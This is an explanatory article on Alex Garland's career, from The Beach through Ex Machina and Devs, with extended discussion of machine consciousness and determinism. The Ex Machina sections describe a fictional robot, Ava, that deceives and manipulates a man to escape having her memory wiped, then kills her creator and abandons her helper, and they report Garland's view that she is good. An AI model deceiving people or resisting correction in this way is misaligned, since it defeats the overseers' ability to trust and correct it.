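# Alex Garland: his career from The Beach to Ex Machina and Devs, and how he came to write about AI

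## How did the author of The Beach become a screenwriter?

Alex Garland, born in London in 1970, is an English novelist, screenwriter and director. He made his name with *The Beach* (1996), a novel about backpackers. He wrote films for other directors for about a decade, then began directing his own scripts, including *Ex Machina* (2014), about a robot that may be conscious, and the television series *Devs* (2020). When he talks about his work, he often refers to sentience and strong AI. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences. Garland doesn't distinguish it from consciousness, and in *The Inner Lives of Robots*, a 2015 interview in Scientific American, he uses "sentient", "conscious" and "self-aware" interchangeably. He uses "strong AI" to mean "humanlike consciousness in a machine", not just a machine that does its tasks well. That definition comes from *Alex Garland*, a long conversation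 in Interview magazine with its editor at large, Christopher Bollen.

### The novels

Garland did not plan to be a novelist. His father, Nicholas Garland, is a newspaper cartoonist, and Garland drew comics into his early twenties. One was a story about backpacking, the same length as a Tintin album. He recalled in Lightspeed's *Alex Garland* that it took him about a year to draw and his father about seven minutes to read, after which Garland decided to stop drawing. He had also hoped to become a foreign correspondent, and he travelled in Asia looking for events to write about. He often wasn't sure what he had seen, and he found he preferred making things up. His first attempt at a long story had shifting points of view and no shape. For the next he chose a single narrator and a fast plot, and looked at other people's novels to see how they showed who was speaking. He couldn't manage conversations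 between three people, so the characters in *The Beach* tend to go off and talk in pairs.

The narrator of The Beach is Richard, a young English traveller. In Bangkok, a disturbed Scotsman who calls himself Daffy Duck leaves him a map and then kills himself. Richard and a French couple follow the map to an island in the Gulf of Thailand, where about thirty travellers live in secret beside a lagoon, near a cannabis field with armed guards. Life there is idyllic for some months, but then food poisoning divides the group, and a shark attack kills one fisherman, injures another and drives a third mad. Sal, the American who runs the camp, hints that Richard should kill the third man to protect morale. The cannabis farmers murder a party of newcomers who had a copy of Richard's map, the community turns on him, and he escapes by raft with four friends.

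Garland told GQ (2025) that the book had been out for about six months when he began to hear that backpackers were passing it around on the Thai islands. He said it took off after they brought it home. Publishers Weekly (1997) listed an American first printing of 150,000 copies and a promotion budget of $150,000. Its reviewer liked the storytelling but thought the themes thin. The promotion seems not to have worked at first, since the journalist Ron Gluckman, writing when Garland was 29, reported that the novel had yet to succeed in the American market.

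*The Beach* had reportedly sold close to 700,000 copies by early 1999 and appeared in 25 languages. These figures are about right but probably too low worldwide. Gluckman also gives 25 languages, but Salon's *Beach nut* (2000), published the week the film came out, gives 27, with 700,000 copies sold in Britain alone and nearly 300,000 in the United States.

Garland did not enjoy the success of The Beach much. He was deep in another book by then and felt little connection to it, and he disliked the scrutiny. Many readers had also misunderstood the novel. He told Interview that he meant it as a criticism of travellers who use Southeast Asia as "a kind of Disneyland of late adolescence", but some read it as a celebration.

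His second novel, *The Tesseract* (1998), follows gangsters, mothers and street children in Manila whose lives intersect, and tells their stories out of order. A tesseract is a four-dimensional cube. He told Lightspeed that the blood drained from the publisher's face when he handed over the manuscript. Someone in New York later suggested that he write again about young people trying to set something up in a foreign place, and he decided he could never work with that person again. The book drew much less attention than *The Beach*, but Penguin Random House still bills it as a national bestseller.

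### Giving back the advance

In January 2000, with the film of *The Beach* about to open, Garland complained to The List (2000) that his publisher was phoning him to demand another success. He had not started a third novel. His agent had negotiated a lucrative contract for two more books while sales of *The Beach* were climbing, but Garland decided to return the money.

By his own accounts, Garland gave up the advance primarily because he did not want to write the books, and owing them weighed on him. He had also started a film about running zombies, and had to say so, knowing how it sounded, when one of the publishers asked him over lunch what he was doing instead. Film sets attracted him too. He had very little to do with the film of *The Beach*, which Danny Boyle directed with Leonardo DiCaprio in the lead. He said in The Playlist's *Alex Garland Reflects On His Career* (2015) that he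 wrote a script, visited Thailand before shooting began and saw a nearly finished cut. But he had watched Boyle, the producer Andrew Macdonald and the screenwriter John Hodge work as a team, and after years alone at a desk it looked like fun, as he told McKittrick in *Alex Garland on Screenwriting*.

British newspapers attributed the missing novel to writer's block, which Garland flatly denies. In an interview collected in Chewbakka's *Alex Garland as a Backpacker*, he complained that he gave so few interviews that he had no chance to contradict the rumour, and that one paper printed a conversation with him about his block in which every quotation was invented. His third novel, *The Coma* (2004), is a short book with illustrations by his father. Its hero, Carl, defends a girl from a group of men on an underground train. They beat him unconscious, and he wakes into a life so strange that he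 cannot tell whether he has woken at all. Some reviewers decided that the coma stood for writer's block, but Garland replied that the book was about a coma.

The denial is believable because he had been writing scripts for most of those years. Still, six years passed between his novels, and he later said he did not want to fill that gap.

### Two films with Danny Boyle

*28 Days Later* (2002) was Garland's first produced screenplay. A young man called Jim wakes in a London hospital to find the city deserted, after a virus that fills people with murderous rage has escaped from a laboratory. Garland got the idea of zombies that run from playing *Resident Evil*, a PlayStation game. Once he got good at it, the game's zombies didn't frighten him, because he could get away from them at "a brisk walk", but its dogs moved fast and made him jump. People often credit the film with inventing running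 zombies, but Garland doubted this in Film Stories' *28 Years Later interview* (2025). He half remembered an older film by Dan O'Bannon that had them, and thought there were probably ten more.

Other things fed into the script. He had come back from a country in serious trouble and found England complacent. He also thought the film of *The Beach* lacked aggression, and he wanted this one to be a sort of punk film, he told The Playlist. The virus is there because dead people climbing out of graves did not interest him and a scientific excuse did, however silly. (He called his own excuse, which involves chimpanzees and violent images, "completely bullshit".)

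Garland learned screenwriting while working on *28 Days Later*. Macdonald returned his first draft, told him the format was wrong and the scenes were far too long, and gave him a real script to look at. Boyle let him sit in on auditions, rehearsals, the shoot and the weekly cuts. Garland thought this was normal until he met other directors. Coming from novels, he didn't believe the director was a film's sole author, because the writer invents the characters and what they say. But he gives Boyle full credit for the sequence most viewers remember, Jim's walk through the empty city, which was about four lines in the script. The film made a lot of money and led to a sequel, *28 Weeks Later* (2007), which Garland did not write. He and Boyle returned to the story with *28 Years Later* in 2025.

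Garland worked with Boyle again on *Sunshine* (2007), in which a crew flies towards the dying sun to restart it. The idea came from an article in *Scientific American* about the far future of the universe, when no energy will be left to keep anything alive. Garland wondered whether someone could decide that, if extinction is certain in the end, the mission is cowardly because it only leaves our descendants to face the horror. One man in the film believes this and tries to stop the crew.

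Garland has been critical of his script ever since. He told Scientific American that he never had the science checked "in the way I should have" and that it did not stand up to scrutiny. The production did take scientific advice. In *Sci-fi is not really about the science*, Kevin Fong (2007) described being asked to talk to the actors and director, and named the physicist Brian Cox as a consultant. Garland probably regrets that nobody made sure the script followed the scientists' advice, which fits his remark to Killer Movie Reviews that he had sacrificed logic and reason for adrenalin. He later sent out the script of *Ex Machina* to be challenged.

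Garland also insists that the worst faults were in the script before Boyle started shooting. The two men agreed about what was wrong but not about how to fix it. Garland wanted everything to serve an argument, while Boyle's instinct was for the visceral, and the film is divided between the two approaches. It lost money. Afterwards Garland decided that he could not work like that again and needed to be able to stop anything he felt strongly should not happen in a film.

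### Never Let Me Go and Dredd

Garland had more power on *Never Let Me Go* (2010), which Mark Romanek directed, and he used it mostly to protect Kazuo Ishiguro's novel. The book follows three friends from an English boarding school who learn that they are clones, raised so that doctors can take their organs. Garland had modelled a stretch of dialogue in *The Beach* on Ishiguro's work, and when he admitted this in a newspaper piece, Ishiguro sent him a kind letter. Garland, by then a friend, asked to adapt the novel, phoned Ishiguro from the set with questions, and came to think of himself as a translator.

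Garland told GQ that adapting *Never Let Me Go* taught him how the story, the people and the ideas grow out of one another in Ishiguro's writing, whereas he had been joining them with superglue. He thinks he was too much in awe, though, and that the film suffers because it gets stuck in one beautiful tone. The screenplay was nominated for a British Independent Film Award, but the film failed commercially.

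*Dredd* (2012), which Garland wrote and co-produced, is a very different film. It is based on a comic strip about Judge Dredd, a policeman with the power to pass sentence and carry it out on the spot. Garland had read the strip since childhood in the British weekly *2000 AD*, and he reread his old comics for the film. In it, Dredd and a trainee enter a huge tower block, and the gang leader who controls it seals the doors and orders their deaths. Garland kept the character close to the original but left out the aliens and robots, which the budget couldn't cover. He had imagined a trilogy, but the film failed at the box office. It then slowly found a devoted audience on home video.

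Pete Travis is credited as the director of *Dredd*. But in 2018 Karl Urban, who plays Dredd, said in JoBlo's *Karl Urban says Alex Garland directed Dredd & updates on reprising role* that Garland "actually directed that movie" and that people should count it as his first film as director. According to CinemaBlend's *Karl Urban Credits Alex Garland With Dredd's Success*, the production reportedly shut Travis out of the editing after a disagreement, and Garland took over.

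Garland gave GQ an account in 2025 that is more generous to Travis. He said the producers had tried to borrow an arrangement from American television, where the head writer rather than the director has the last word, and that on a film set it made "a bloody mess". In his view, Travis was in an impossible position, did some crucial things and deserves to be called the director. In the same interview, Garland admits to "ghost directing" on some of the films before *Ex Machina*. Urban was on the set, so his account carries weight, but Garland has no obvious motive for playing down his own part. Garland and Travis probably both directed *Dredd*, without either being fully in charge. Garland resolved never to work that way again, and to do the director's job openly next time.

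While working on films, Garland also co-wrote the video game *Enslaved: Odyssey to the West* (2010), which won a Writers' Guild of Great Britain award. He was credited as story supervisor on *DmC: Devil May Cry* (2013), though he says he did nothing on it.

### Closed communities

Garland tends to describe his career as a series of abrupt changes of direction. He told The Ringer (2018) that he always reacts against what he has just made, so a small, sad film led to an ultraviolent one. Critics have seen more continuity. Empire's reviewer of *Ex Machina* noted that the tribe on the beach, Ishiguro's school and the sealed tower block are all claustrophobic communities. Bollen's list of Garland's recurring themes began with utopias ruined by the people who conceive them. *The Beach*, at least, has an obvious predecessor in William Golding's *Lord of the Flies*, about schoolboys who turn savage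 on an island, and SF Encyclopedia's *Garland, Alex* treats the echoes as deliberate.

The pattern fits some of the works much better than others. The travellers on the island wreck their own paradise, and the saboteur in *Sunshine* had himself been sent to save mankind. But the school in *Never Let Me Go*, which was Ishiguro's invention, does not break down, and is horrifying because it works exactly as intended. *The Tesseract* also fits less well, because it ranges over a whole city.

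When Film Stories asked why he keeps returning to self-destruction, Garland said it was "a bit of a mystery" to him. He said most people are friendly and reasonable and try to be good parents and do their jobs well, yet the same people can turn on their own families with very little prompting. He told Interview magazine that he starts a story with an agenda, about backpacking or atheism or consciousness, and that it begins "like an argument in my head".

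## How did Ex Machina come about, and what does it say about a conscious machine?

*Ex Machina*, the first film Garland directed under his own name, is about a young programmer who has to decide whether a robot is conscious. It grew out of an argument. For years a friend of Garland's, well read in neuroscience, had been telling him that no machine could ever be sentient. The friend followed Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who thinks that consciousness involves something science has yet to understand, and that computers will turn out to lack it. Garland disliked this on instinct. He told Scientific American that it would be "ridiculous" for him to take on Penrose, but he started reading about AI to keep up with his friend. (He may have leaned the other way since childhood. At eleven or twelve he wrote simple programs on a home computer, and sometimes felt that it had a mind of its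 own.)

The reading led him to *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) by Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. As Garland understood the book, Shanahan proposed to treat consciousness as physical until he reached a metaphysical obstacle, which Shanahan didn't expect to find. Garland said in Popular Science's *Writer/Director Alex Garland Discusses His Latest AI-Inspired Film ‘Ex Machina’* that he felt "instinctively attached" to the argument.

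This summary makes Shanahan sound more like an ordinary materialist than he is. He draws heavily on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) sets aside both the standard physical theories of mind and their rivals, because they all begin by separating the mental from the physical. Shanahan prefers to ask how people would come to talk about and treat a strange creature after spending time with it in a shared world. On that view there is no further, hidden fact about whether the creature is conscious, whereas Garland's film depends on there being one.

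Garland wrote the first draft while preparing *Dredd*, as a relief from it. He told Motherboard that he likes to get a first draft down in three to five days, without any craft. He then put it away until *Dredd* was finished and rewrote most of it. The two men in the story changed completely, and only the robot survived. (Scientific American quotes him as having worked on "this film" for about fifteen years, but that is roughly how long he had worked in films at all, which is probably what he meant.)

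After *Sunshine*, Garland sent the *Ex Machina* script to Shanahan and several others. In *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina’s questions* (Robinson, 2015), he said he wanted them to tell him what was wrong, rather than give him excuses for keeping it. Shanahan and the science writer Adam Rutherford became consultants, and the ISBN of Shanahan's book appears in the film as a hidden joke.

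### A test with the machine in plain sight

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. In Garland's script, the judge sits opposite the machine. An unnamed reader pointed out that a Turing test only works if the judge can't see the machine, so Garland put the objection and an answer into the dialogue. Caleb, the programmer, raises it, and Nathan, who built the robot, replies that she would easily pass for human if he hid her. Nathan wants to know whether Caleb will still think she is conscious when he can see that she is a robot. Garland called this "almost like a sort of post-Turing test" in NPR's *More Fear Of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence In 'Ex Machina'*.

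Caleb works for Blue Book, a search company that Nathan founded, and thinks he has won a staff lottery for a week at Nathan's house in the wilderness. The robot, Ava, has a woman's face and hands and a partly transparent body with machinery inside. Nathan made her mind out of Blue Book's search data and taught her faces and voices by secretly switching on the cameras and microphones in the world's mobile phones. Garland told Scientific American that a potential backer of the film doubted a phone could do this but accepted the walking, talking robot.

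The two men refine the question over the week. Caleb worries that conversation is the wrong test. He says that playing against a chess computer can show whether it plays well, but not whether it knows that it is playing chess. Nathan tells him to stop analysing and say how he feels about Ava. Later he asks how Ava feels about Caleb, since she might like him or might be pretending to.

Ava has learned to cause power cuts that shut off Nathan's cameras, and during one she warns Caleb not to trust Nathan. Caleb then discovers that Nathan plans to wipe Ava's memory and build a better model, as he has done with a series of captive robots before her, and agrees to help her escape. Nathan then reveals that he picked Caleb for his emotional profile and was really testing whether Ava could use him to get out. This would take self-awareness, imagination and a grasp of what Caleb felt, so Nathan counts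 her success as proof of a real mind.

Nathan notices the plan too late. Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors, and Ava walks out. Kyoko, Nathan's silent robot servant, stabs him in the back, and Ava kills him. She covers herself with skin from the earlier models, leaves Caleb locked in and shouting, and takes the helicopter that was meant for him. In the last scene, she stands at a busy city crossing.

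### Does a good liar have feelings?

The escape shows how intelligent Ava is. She keeps a goal in mind for days, hides it from one man, works out what the other will do if he pities her, and adjusts when things change. It is much less clear why any of this would require experience. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Shanahan said he was inclined to think that human-level intelligence does not require consciousness. He could imagine a machine that clearly understands its surroundings but has no emotions and cannot suffer, and an Ava of that kind could carry out the same plan.

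Nathan seems to assume that nobody can fake a feeling well without having had feelings. This is roughly true of people, since an actor playing fear can draw on having been afraid. But Ava can draw on a record of how millions of people look, sound and behave when they are frightened or in love. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses this difficulty in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023). Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner had suggested testing a machine by how well it describes consciousness, and Chalmers asks whether anyone could build a language model that does this without training it on similar text. Ava would be an especially poor candidate for such a test because her training data covers nearly everyone.

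None of this shows that Ava feels nothing. People also learn to express their feelings by copying others, and we don't doubt their feelings because of it. Whether a machine like her could feel anything depends on what consciousness is, and specialists still disagree about that, so Garland and his friend's argument remains unsettled. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, thinks consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. If he is right, Ava feels nothing, however well she plans. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that the experts don't know.

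### Mary's room

In one of their sessions, Caleb tells Ava about Mary, a scientist who knows everything about colour, including its wavelengths and how the eye and brain process it, but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she walks out and sees a blue sky, she learns what seeing colour is like. Caleb compares the computer to Mary in the room and the human to Mary after she leaves.

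The philosopher Frank Jackson, who invented Mary in 1982, argued that because she already knew every physical fact about colour and still learned something when she went outside, the physical facts cannot be all the facts. Philosophers who reject this conclusion often say that Mary gains an ability, such as recognising or imagining blue, or meets an old fact in a new way, rather than learning a new fact. Jackson later gave the argument up. Garland drew a more modest point from it, telling Popular Science that Mary shows there are "some things we can only know by experiencing them". He connected her with qualia, the philosophers' word for what an experience is like from the inside.

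Mary's story is an odd choice for a film by someone who had just been won over by a physical account of the mind, and it works better as a picture of Ava's life than as an argument about whether she is conscious. Like Mary, Ava has spent her life in one room with a vast amount of information about a world she has never seen, and at the end she goes out into it. But Mary was already conscious in her room, where she saw black, white and grey. Going out into the city will give Ava new experiences only if she was already able to have them.

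### Is Ava good?

Garland sees Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, as a conscious being whom people had imprisoned, and who made some judgements about how to get out. "Ava's good, in my opinion," he told Lex Fridman, an AI researcher who hosts a podcast, in 2020. He disagrees with the many viewers who took the film for the story of an evil robot who kills because a machine has no empathy. In 2015 he told Motherboard that Ava is the film's real protagonist, and that he deliberately led the audience to assume it was Caleb. Caleb's job is to work out what is going on in her head, but at some point he starts thinking about what she means to him instead.

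Much of the ending does look different from Ava's point of view, since Nathan was going to erase her and Caleb was her only way out. Garland also claims that the machines empathise with each other, even if they don't empathise with the men, but the film supports this less well. Ava speaks to Kyoko, Kyoko attacks Nathan, and he strikes her down. Ava looks briefly at the two bodies and leaves. She may have felt something for Kyoko, but she may equally have used her as she used Caleb.

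Ava also leaves Caleb to die, although he had helped her and was no longer in her way. When Fridman asked what sort of world Ava would create if she had power, Garland compared her to a fifteen-year-old who stabs someone after growing up with addicted parents and no hope. He said that knowing the boy's history changes how we judge him, but that we would still be wary of making him president. Ava's history is a good reason to blame her less for what she did to Caleb, but it is hard to see how it makes her good.

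Garland's best evidence that Ava is conscious is that she smiles when nobody is watching. After she has escaped, and just before she leaves the building, she crosses a room, looks over her shoulder and smiles. He told Fridman it slightly bugged him that nobody had ever noticed it. He thought a smile like that, with nobody there to see it, was the best sign of what is going on inside someone, and he called this one the answer to the test. He suspected that viewers who did see it took it for gloating.

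Everything Ava has shown us before the smile could have been for Caleb's or Nathan's benefit. She smiles when no one is watching, which is evidence that she isn't performing for anyone. But it doesn't show that she feels pleased, because a machine that learned its expressions from human faces might smile after a success with or without an audience, just as it might walk like a person in an empty corridor.

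In the same conversation, Garland was more sceptical about HAL, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL tells the astronaut who is shutting it down that it is afraid. Garland said this might be fear, or might just be a sensible thing to say to someone you want to stop. He could have said the same about nearly every line he wrote for Ava, but he knows she is conscious because he made her up. In 2015 he was sometimes less willing to settle the matter. He listed whether she has an emotional life or only imitates one among the questions he didn't want to answer for Robinson, although he was already calling her "a sentient creature" in Popular Science.

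He also told Fridman that seeming conscious is not enough, which counts against his own test. He said we could build something we knew was not conscious, and it could still give a very good account of itself. People are especially bad judges because they "project sentience into things that don't have sentience", as when someone feels that a misbehaving computer is deliberately working against them.

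*Ex Machina* exploits this weakness. Garland told NPR that the trick was to show the audience something unmistakably a machine, then gradually take away their sense that it was one. The sound designers gave Ava a pulse like a heartbeat and a faint nursery quality to make her seem innocent. Alicia Vikander, who plays her, decided against robotic movements and moved like a person who never makes a mistake.

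### The Garland test

Shanahan later called Nathan's question the Garland test. A machine passes if people who know that it is a machine still judge it to be conscious. He discussed the idea in "Conscious exotica", a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, and he adds that passing does not show whether the machine really is conscious. The judge can't mistake the machine for a person, as Turing's judge can, so we learn mostly about the judge.

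By Shanahan's standards, Ava is a much stronger candidate for consciousness than the chatbots that came after her. He thinks that talk of consciousness belongs among creatures with bodies, who can look at the same things, hand each other objects and see each other flinch, all of which Ava can do. In 2024 he argued that a chatbot is not even a candidate, because nobody can be with it in a shared world. A year later he was less dismissive. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) placed chatbots at the very edge of the cases where words like "conscious" have any use, and observed that even people who understand how they work find it hard to resist the feeling of meeting another mind.

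Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) write in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* that current systems have already passed the Garland test for a significant proportion of users. They cite 2025 polling which suggests that around 10% of adults think AI is already conscious. That is far from a majority, but still a lot of people. The polling is also about AI in general, whereas Nathan wanted to know how someone would feel after a week of conversation.

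Pollak and colleagues also suggest harder versions of the test. In the strong version, the user has a reasonable technical understanding of how the machine works. In what they call the anti-Garland test, the machine keeps telling the user that it is not conscious, and it passes if the user decides it is conscious and lying.

Garland seems to have overestimated what a machine would need for people to see it as conscious. He gave Ava a face, a body and something like a heartbeat. Chalmers does note that people are especially likely to see anything with eyes as conscious. But in the 1960s users already treated ELIZA, a very simple program that exchanged typed messages, as if it were conscious, and chatbots have since convinced many more people with little besides text.

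Recent writers on the film tend to see it this way. In *Alex Garland's Directorial Debut Is Still A Timely Reminder*, Hill says people who think their phone empathises with them are making Caleb's mistake. *Arbeiderne som forsvant* (2026), a Norwegian essay in Montages, emphasises how easily we get hooked on machines that play on our need to be understood.

### The lone inventor and the naked robots

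AI researchers often complain that nobody could build Ava alone in a house in the mountains. Fridman admitted that he had first watched the film defensively, looking for flaws, and Garland agreed with him about this one. Garland said that *Ex Machina* is a thought experiment that puts four people in a house, and that it doesn't make sense if you ask who made the parts or whether they knew what the parts were for. He thought that even Ava's way of walking was a very long way off. This is consistent with his wish in 2015 for the film to survive inspection, because he had asked his readers to check its thinking about consciousness, which an explanation of where Nathan got the parts would not have improved.

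The film's treatment of women's bodies is more serious, and Angela Watercutter of Wired was among the critics who objected to it in 2015. No human woman has a significant part, and all of Nathan's robots look like young women. He uses Kyoko for sex, keeps the earlier models naked in cupboards, and more or less admits that he designed Ava's face from Caleb's pornography searches.

Garland told Robinson that the nudity was an "attack on the viewer" and should make people feel hostile. He included aggressive moments like this to avoid the single tone of *Never Let Me Go*. He was also interested in where gender resides. He said it is easy to argue that Ava has no gender, yet "he" sounds wrong for her and "it" sounds disrespectful, and if you moved her mind into a male body, everyone would switch to "he" at once.

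The academic reviewer Nick Jones took Garland's side and argued that the film equates women with machines to criticise the men who do so. The plot supports this reading, since both men misjudge Ava partly because of how she looks, and both suffer for it. But a director can intend a scene as criticism and still put women's bodies on display. The long sequence in which Ava puts on another robot's skin and studies herself naked in the mirrors is hard to explain as criticism of anyone.

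Some reviewers also disliked the violent ending. Ignatiy Vishnevetsky of The A.V. Club thought that a film of ideas had turned into a corny slasher, and Garland says almost the same thing went wrong with *Sunshine*. The complaint is less fair to *Ex Machina*, where violence is to be expected because Nathan locks up a series of intelligent machines and sets the latest one the task of escaping.

### A cheap film with an Oscar

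Garland kept the budget low so that nobody would ask him to simplify the ideas. The film cost $15 million, and he shot it in six weeks, four at Pinewood Studios near London and two in Norway, where a mountain hotel served as part of Nathan's house. Universal released it in Britain in January 2015 but declined to release it in the United States, where A24 did so that April. The marketing used the line "There is nothing more human than the will to survive". In *Alex Garland on Artificial Intelligence*, Bray asked Garland whether he agreed. Garland laughed and said no, because a dog also has the will to survive.

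*Ex Machina* took about $38 million worldwide, a good return after the losses on *Sunshine* and *Dredd*. Garland was nominated for the Academy Award for best original screenplay but lost to *Spotlight*. The film won the award for visual effects, beating *Mad Max: Fury Road*, *The Martian*, *The Revenant* and *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, all of which cost many times as much. The effects team filmed Ava's scenes with and without Vikander so they could keep her face and hands, paint out most of the rest of her, and show the room behind her through the gaps in the machinery.

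## What did Garland make after Ex Machina, and what is Devs about?

In Garland's next film, *Annihilation* (2018), a party of women, one of them played by Natalie Portman, enters the Shimmer, a coloured haze spreading over part of the American South and mutating the plants and animals inside it. Garland wrote the script from his memory of Jeff VanderMeer's novel and departed from it a good deal, which Film Comment's *Deep Focus* counted in the film's favour. An alien causes the Shimmer, and Garland wanted it to have no human motives. Aliens in films usually want to eat us, enslave us or take our water, which he thought were all very human motives. When Lex Fridman wondered in their 2020 interview whether this alien was a sort of biologist, Garland replied that Fridman was already giving it a human purpose. He roughly imagined that it lived much more slowly than people do but faster than evolution,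 and that it reacted to its surroundings rather as an octopus changes colour. He didn't know why it reacted, and he avoided working it out because any answer would have come from his own way of thinking.

He then moved to television. He told The A.V. Club (*Devs creator Alex Garland on Silicon Valley’s “cult” vibe*) that he had always kept his creative freedom in film, but only through bruising fights. The American channel FX read eight finished scripts and told him to go ahead.

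### A machine that shows the past

*Devs* (2020) is about a machine that can show any moment of the past and, up to a point, the future. Garland wrote and directed all eight episodes, and he calls the series a companion piece to *Ex Machina*. The machine predicts and simulates, but it is not a conscious AI like Ava. It has no personality or wishes, and the plot never depends on whether it feels anything.

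The machine belongs to Amaya, a quantum computing company near San Francisco. Sergei, who works there on AI, shows the company's head, Forest, a program that simulates a worm. Forest promotes him to Devs, a secret division in a bunker in the woods. Sergei turns out to be a Russian spy. He reads the code, vomits when he understands it, and secretly records it with his watch. Forest has him suffocated, and the head of security fakes a video of his suicide. Sergei's girlfriend, Lily Chan, an engineer at the same company, doesn't believe the video, and the thriller follows her as she tries to find out what happened.

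Viewers learn what the machine does long before Lily does. The Devs team use it to watch the Crucifixion, at first as a blur, and Marilyn Monroe's wedding night with Arthur Miller. The machine depends on determinism, the view that earlier events allow only one future. Forest says that people run on tram lines. The Ringer's *Making Sense of the Science and Philosophy of ‘Devs’* traces determinism to the French scientist Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole past and future because it knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it.

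Forest wants this to be true because of his daughter, also called Amaya. She died in a car crash while her mother was driving and talking to him on the phone. He may be partly to blame if he could have chosen not to have that conversation, but if determinism is true, the call and the crash were settled before he was born. In the fifth episode, Katie, his chief designer, tells him that if the machine works there is no free will, and if it doesn't he is guilty. Sebastián-Martín (2021), in *Silicon Valley as Cult?*, takes this to mean guilty of murder and other crimes. But Katie and Forest are discussing why he started the project, so she more likely means the crash.

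### One world or many

The machine's early projections are fuzzy. Lyndon, a young programmer, gets clear sound by rewriting the program to assume a different interpretation of quantum mechanics, and Forest fires him for it.

Quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller things, generally predicts only how likely each outcome of a measurement is, and physicists disagree about what this means. Forest favours the de Broglie–Bohm theory, in which every particle has a definite position and a wave guides its motion. In this theory, only one outcome happens, and we can't be sure which because we don't know exactly where the particles are. Lyndon uses the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch of reality. The observer splits too, and each copy sees one result.

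Forest and Lyndon disagree about how many futures there are. As The Conversation explained, neither theory leaves anything to chance. The laws produce a single future in Forest's theory and a vast number in Lyndon's, each as inevitable as if it were the only one. Some writers on the series mistook this for a disagreement between determinism and free will, and Den of Geek's *Devs* interview with Garland wrongly describes Lyndon's method as nondeterministic.

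That is still enough to spoil the machine for Forest. Garland told Den of Geek that the girl on the screen may now be the Amaya of some other world, and Forest wants his own. There are also branches in which the car got home safely, though Forest had been telling himself that the crash was inevitable. The fifth episode shows some of these branches superimposed on the crash.

Forest has less reason to think that the many-worlds interpretation makes him guilty. If determinism excuses him, many worlds does too, because the laws of physics still settle the choice in each branch. The Conversation gives the example of someone who picks a cheese sandwich in one branch and a tuna sandwich in another. Neither version of the person could have picked the other sandwich. Likewise, a version of Forest who hung up in time would deserve no credit for it.

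But determinism may not excuse him. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think an action can be free even if earlier events made it inevitable. Erin Flynn of Ohio Wesleyan University told The Ringer that compatibilists distinguish between being caused to do something and being forced to do it against your will. On this view Forest is still not guilty of the crash, which he never wanted, but he is guilty of murdering Sergei, which he wanted.

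Katie is more practical than Forest. She applies Lyndon's method to light and gets a sharp colour picture of Amaya, and Forest weeps. When Lyndon asks for his job back, she tells him to prove his faith in many worlds by balancing high above a dam, since he will only be conscious in the branches where he doesn't fall. He tries it and falls. Even if many worlds is true, this was a terrible idea, because Lyndon dies in a great many branches.

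### Lily throws away the gun

The machine can show the future only up to a certain moment, after which it shows static. Just before that moment, it shows Lily forcing Forest at gunpoint into the capsule that connects the laboratory to the outside, shooting him, and dying when the capsule falls. Forest shows Lily the scene before it happens. She takes him into the capsule as predicted, but throws the gun out as the doors close. Stewart, a programmer who has decided that someone must stop the project, makes the capsule fall anyway, killing Lily and Forest.

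According to Gizmodo Australia, Katie calls Lily's act "the original sin, disobedience". In The A.V. Club's review of the finale, the act is an exercise of free will, which Lily had always had, and it creates a new branch. But her act can also be explained without free will. The machine now uses the many-worlds interpretation, so it may have shown a branch in which Lily kept the gun, while the Lily we follow was in another. Physical laws would have determined what both of them did.

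It is harder to explain why nobody had disobeyed before. In the seventh episode, the team watch a projection of themselves a moment ahead and helplessly repeat whatever they have just heard themselves say. Several philosophers defended this scene in The Ringer. Ben Lennertz of Colgate University pointed out that in a deterministic universe, watching the projection is itself fixed by earlier events. Flynn added that people do what the machine predicts partly because they have seen the prediction, and that the machine would have predicted something else if they hadn't.

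This shows only that people might conform to a prediction they have seen, not that they must. In his 2020 blog post *The quantum computer that knows all*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found it wildly implausible that people would obey the predictions, even as a matter of ordinary human behaviour. One of his readers suggested programming a light to come on in one second only if the machine shows it staying off, so that whatever the machine shows will be wrong. A light switch has no free will, so Lily doesn't need free will to do the opposite of what she has seen.

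Garland seems to know this. He told Fridman that if you announced what someone would do in ten seconds, the experiment probably wouldn't go as planned. It would be better to predict something in another room, where knowing the prediction couldn't change the outcome.

Katie uploads the dead Forest and Lily into the machine. In the world we see, Forest has his wife and his daughter, Amaya, back, and Lily returns to Jamie, the former boyfriend who helped her. But the machine contains many worlds, and some of the others are much less pleasant, as TV Guide noted. Forest knows this and agrees to go in, so he gets Amaya back by accepting the many-worlds theory he fired Lyndon for using. The Nation's *Between God and Science in the Surreal Silicon Valley of 'Devs'* found this ending rather conventional because it offers only two portraits of grief and doesn't address what such a machine would do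 to everyone else.

### What a quantum computer could do

Garland gives the popular explanation of quantum computers. An ordinary computer works with ones and zeros, while a quantum bit can be both at once, so the power grows enormously as you add more. This leaves out the hard part, getting a useful answer at the end. A quantum computer has to make the possibilities interfere like waves, so that wrong answers tend to cancel and right ones reinforce each other. Aaronson told The Ringer that this gives a dramatic advantage on relatively few, specialised problems, and that reconstructing what Christ looked like on the cross is not one of them. Those problems include predicting the rate of a chemical reaction and factoring very large numbers, which matters because much encryption depends on factoring being difficult.

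More computing power of any kind wouldn't help much, because the machine would lack the data. The details needed to work out which of many possible pasts happened are now in tiny movements of air and in radiation that left the Earth long ago. Small errors also grow very quickly in such a calculation. Aaronson thought it a huge understatement to say that the picture would only blur when the simulation ran back two thousand years. Even in principle, the best any computer could do is give a range of possible pasts and futures.

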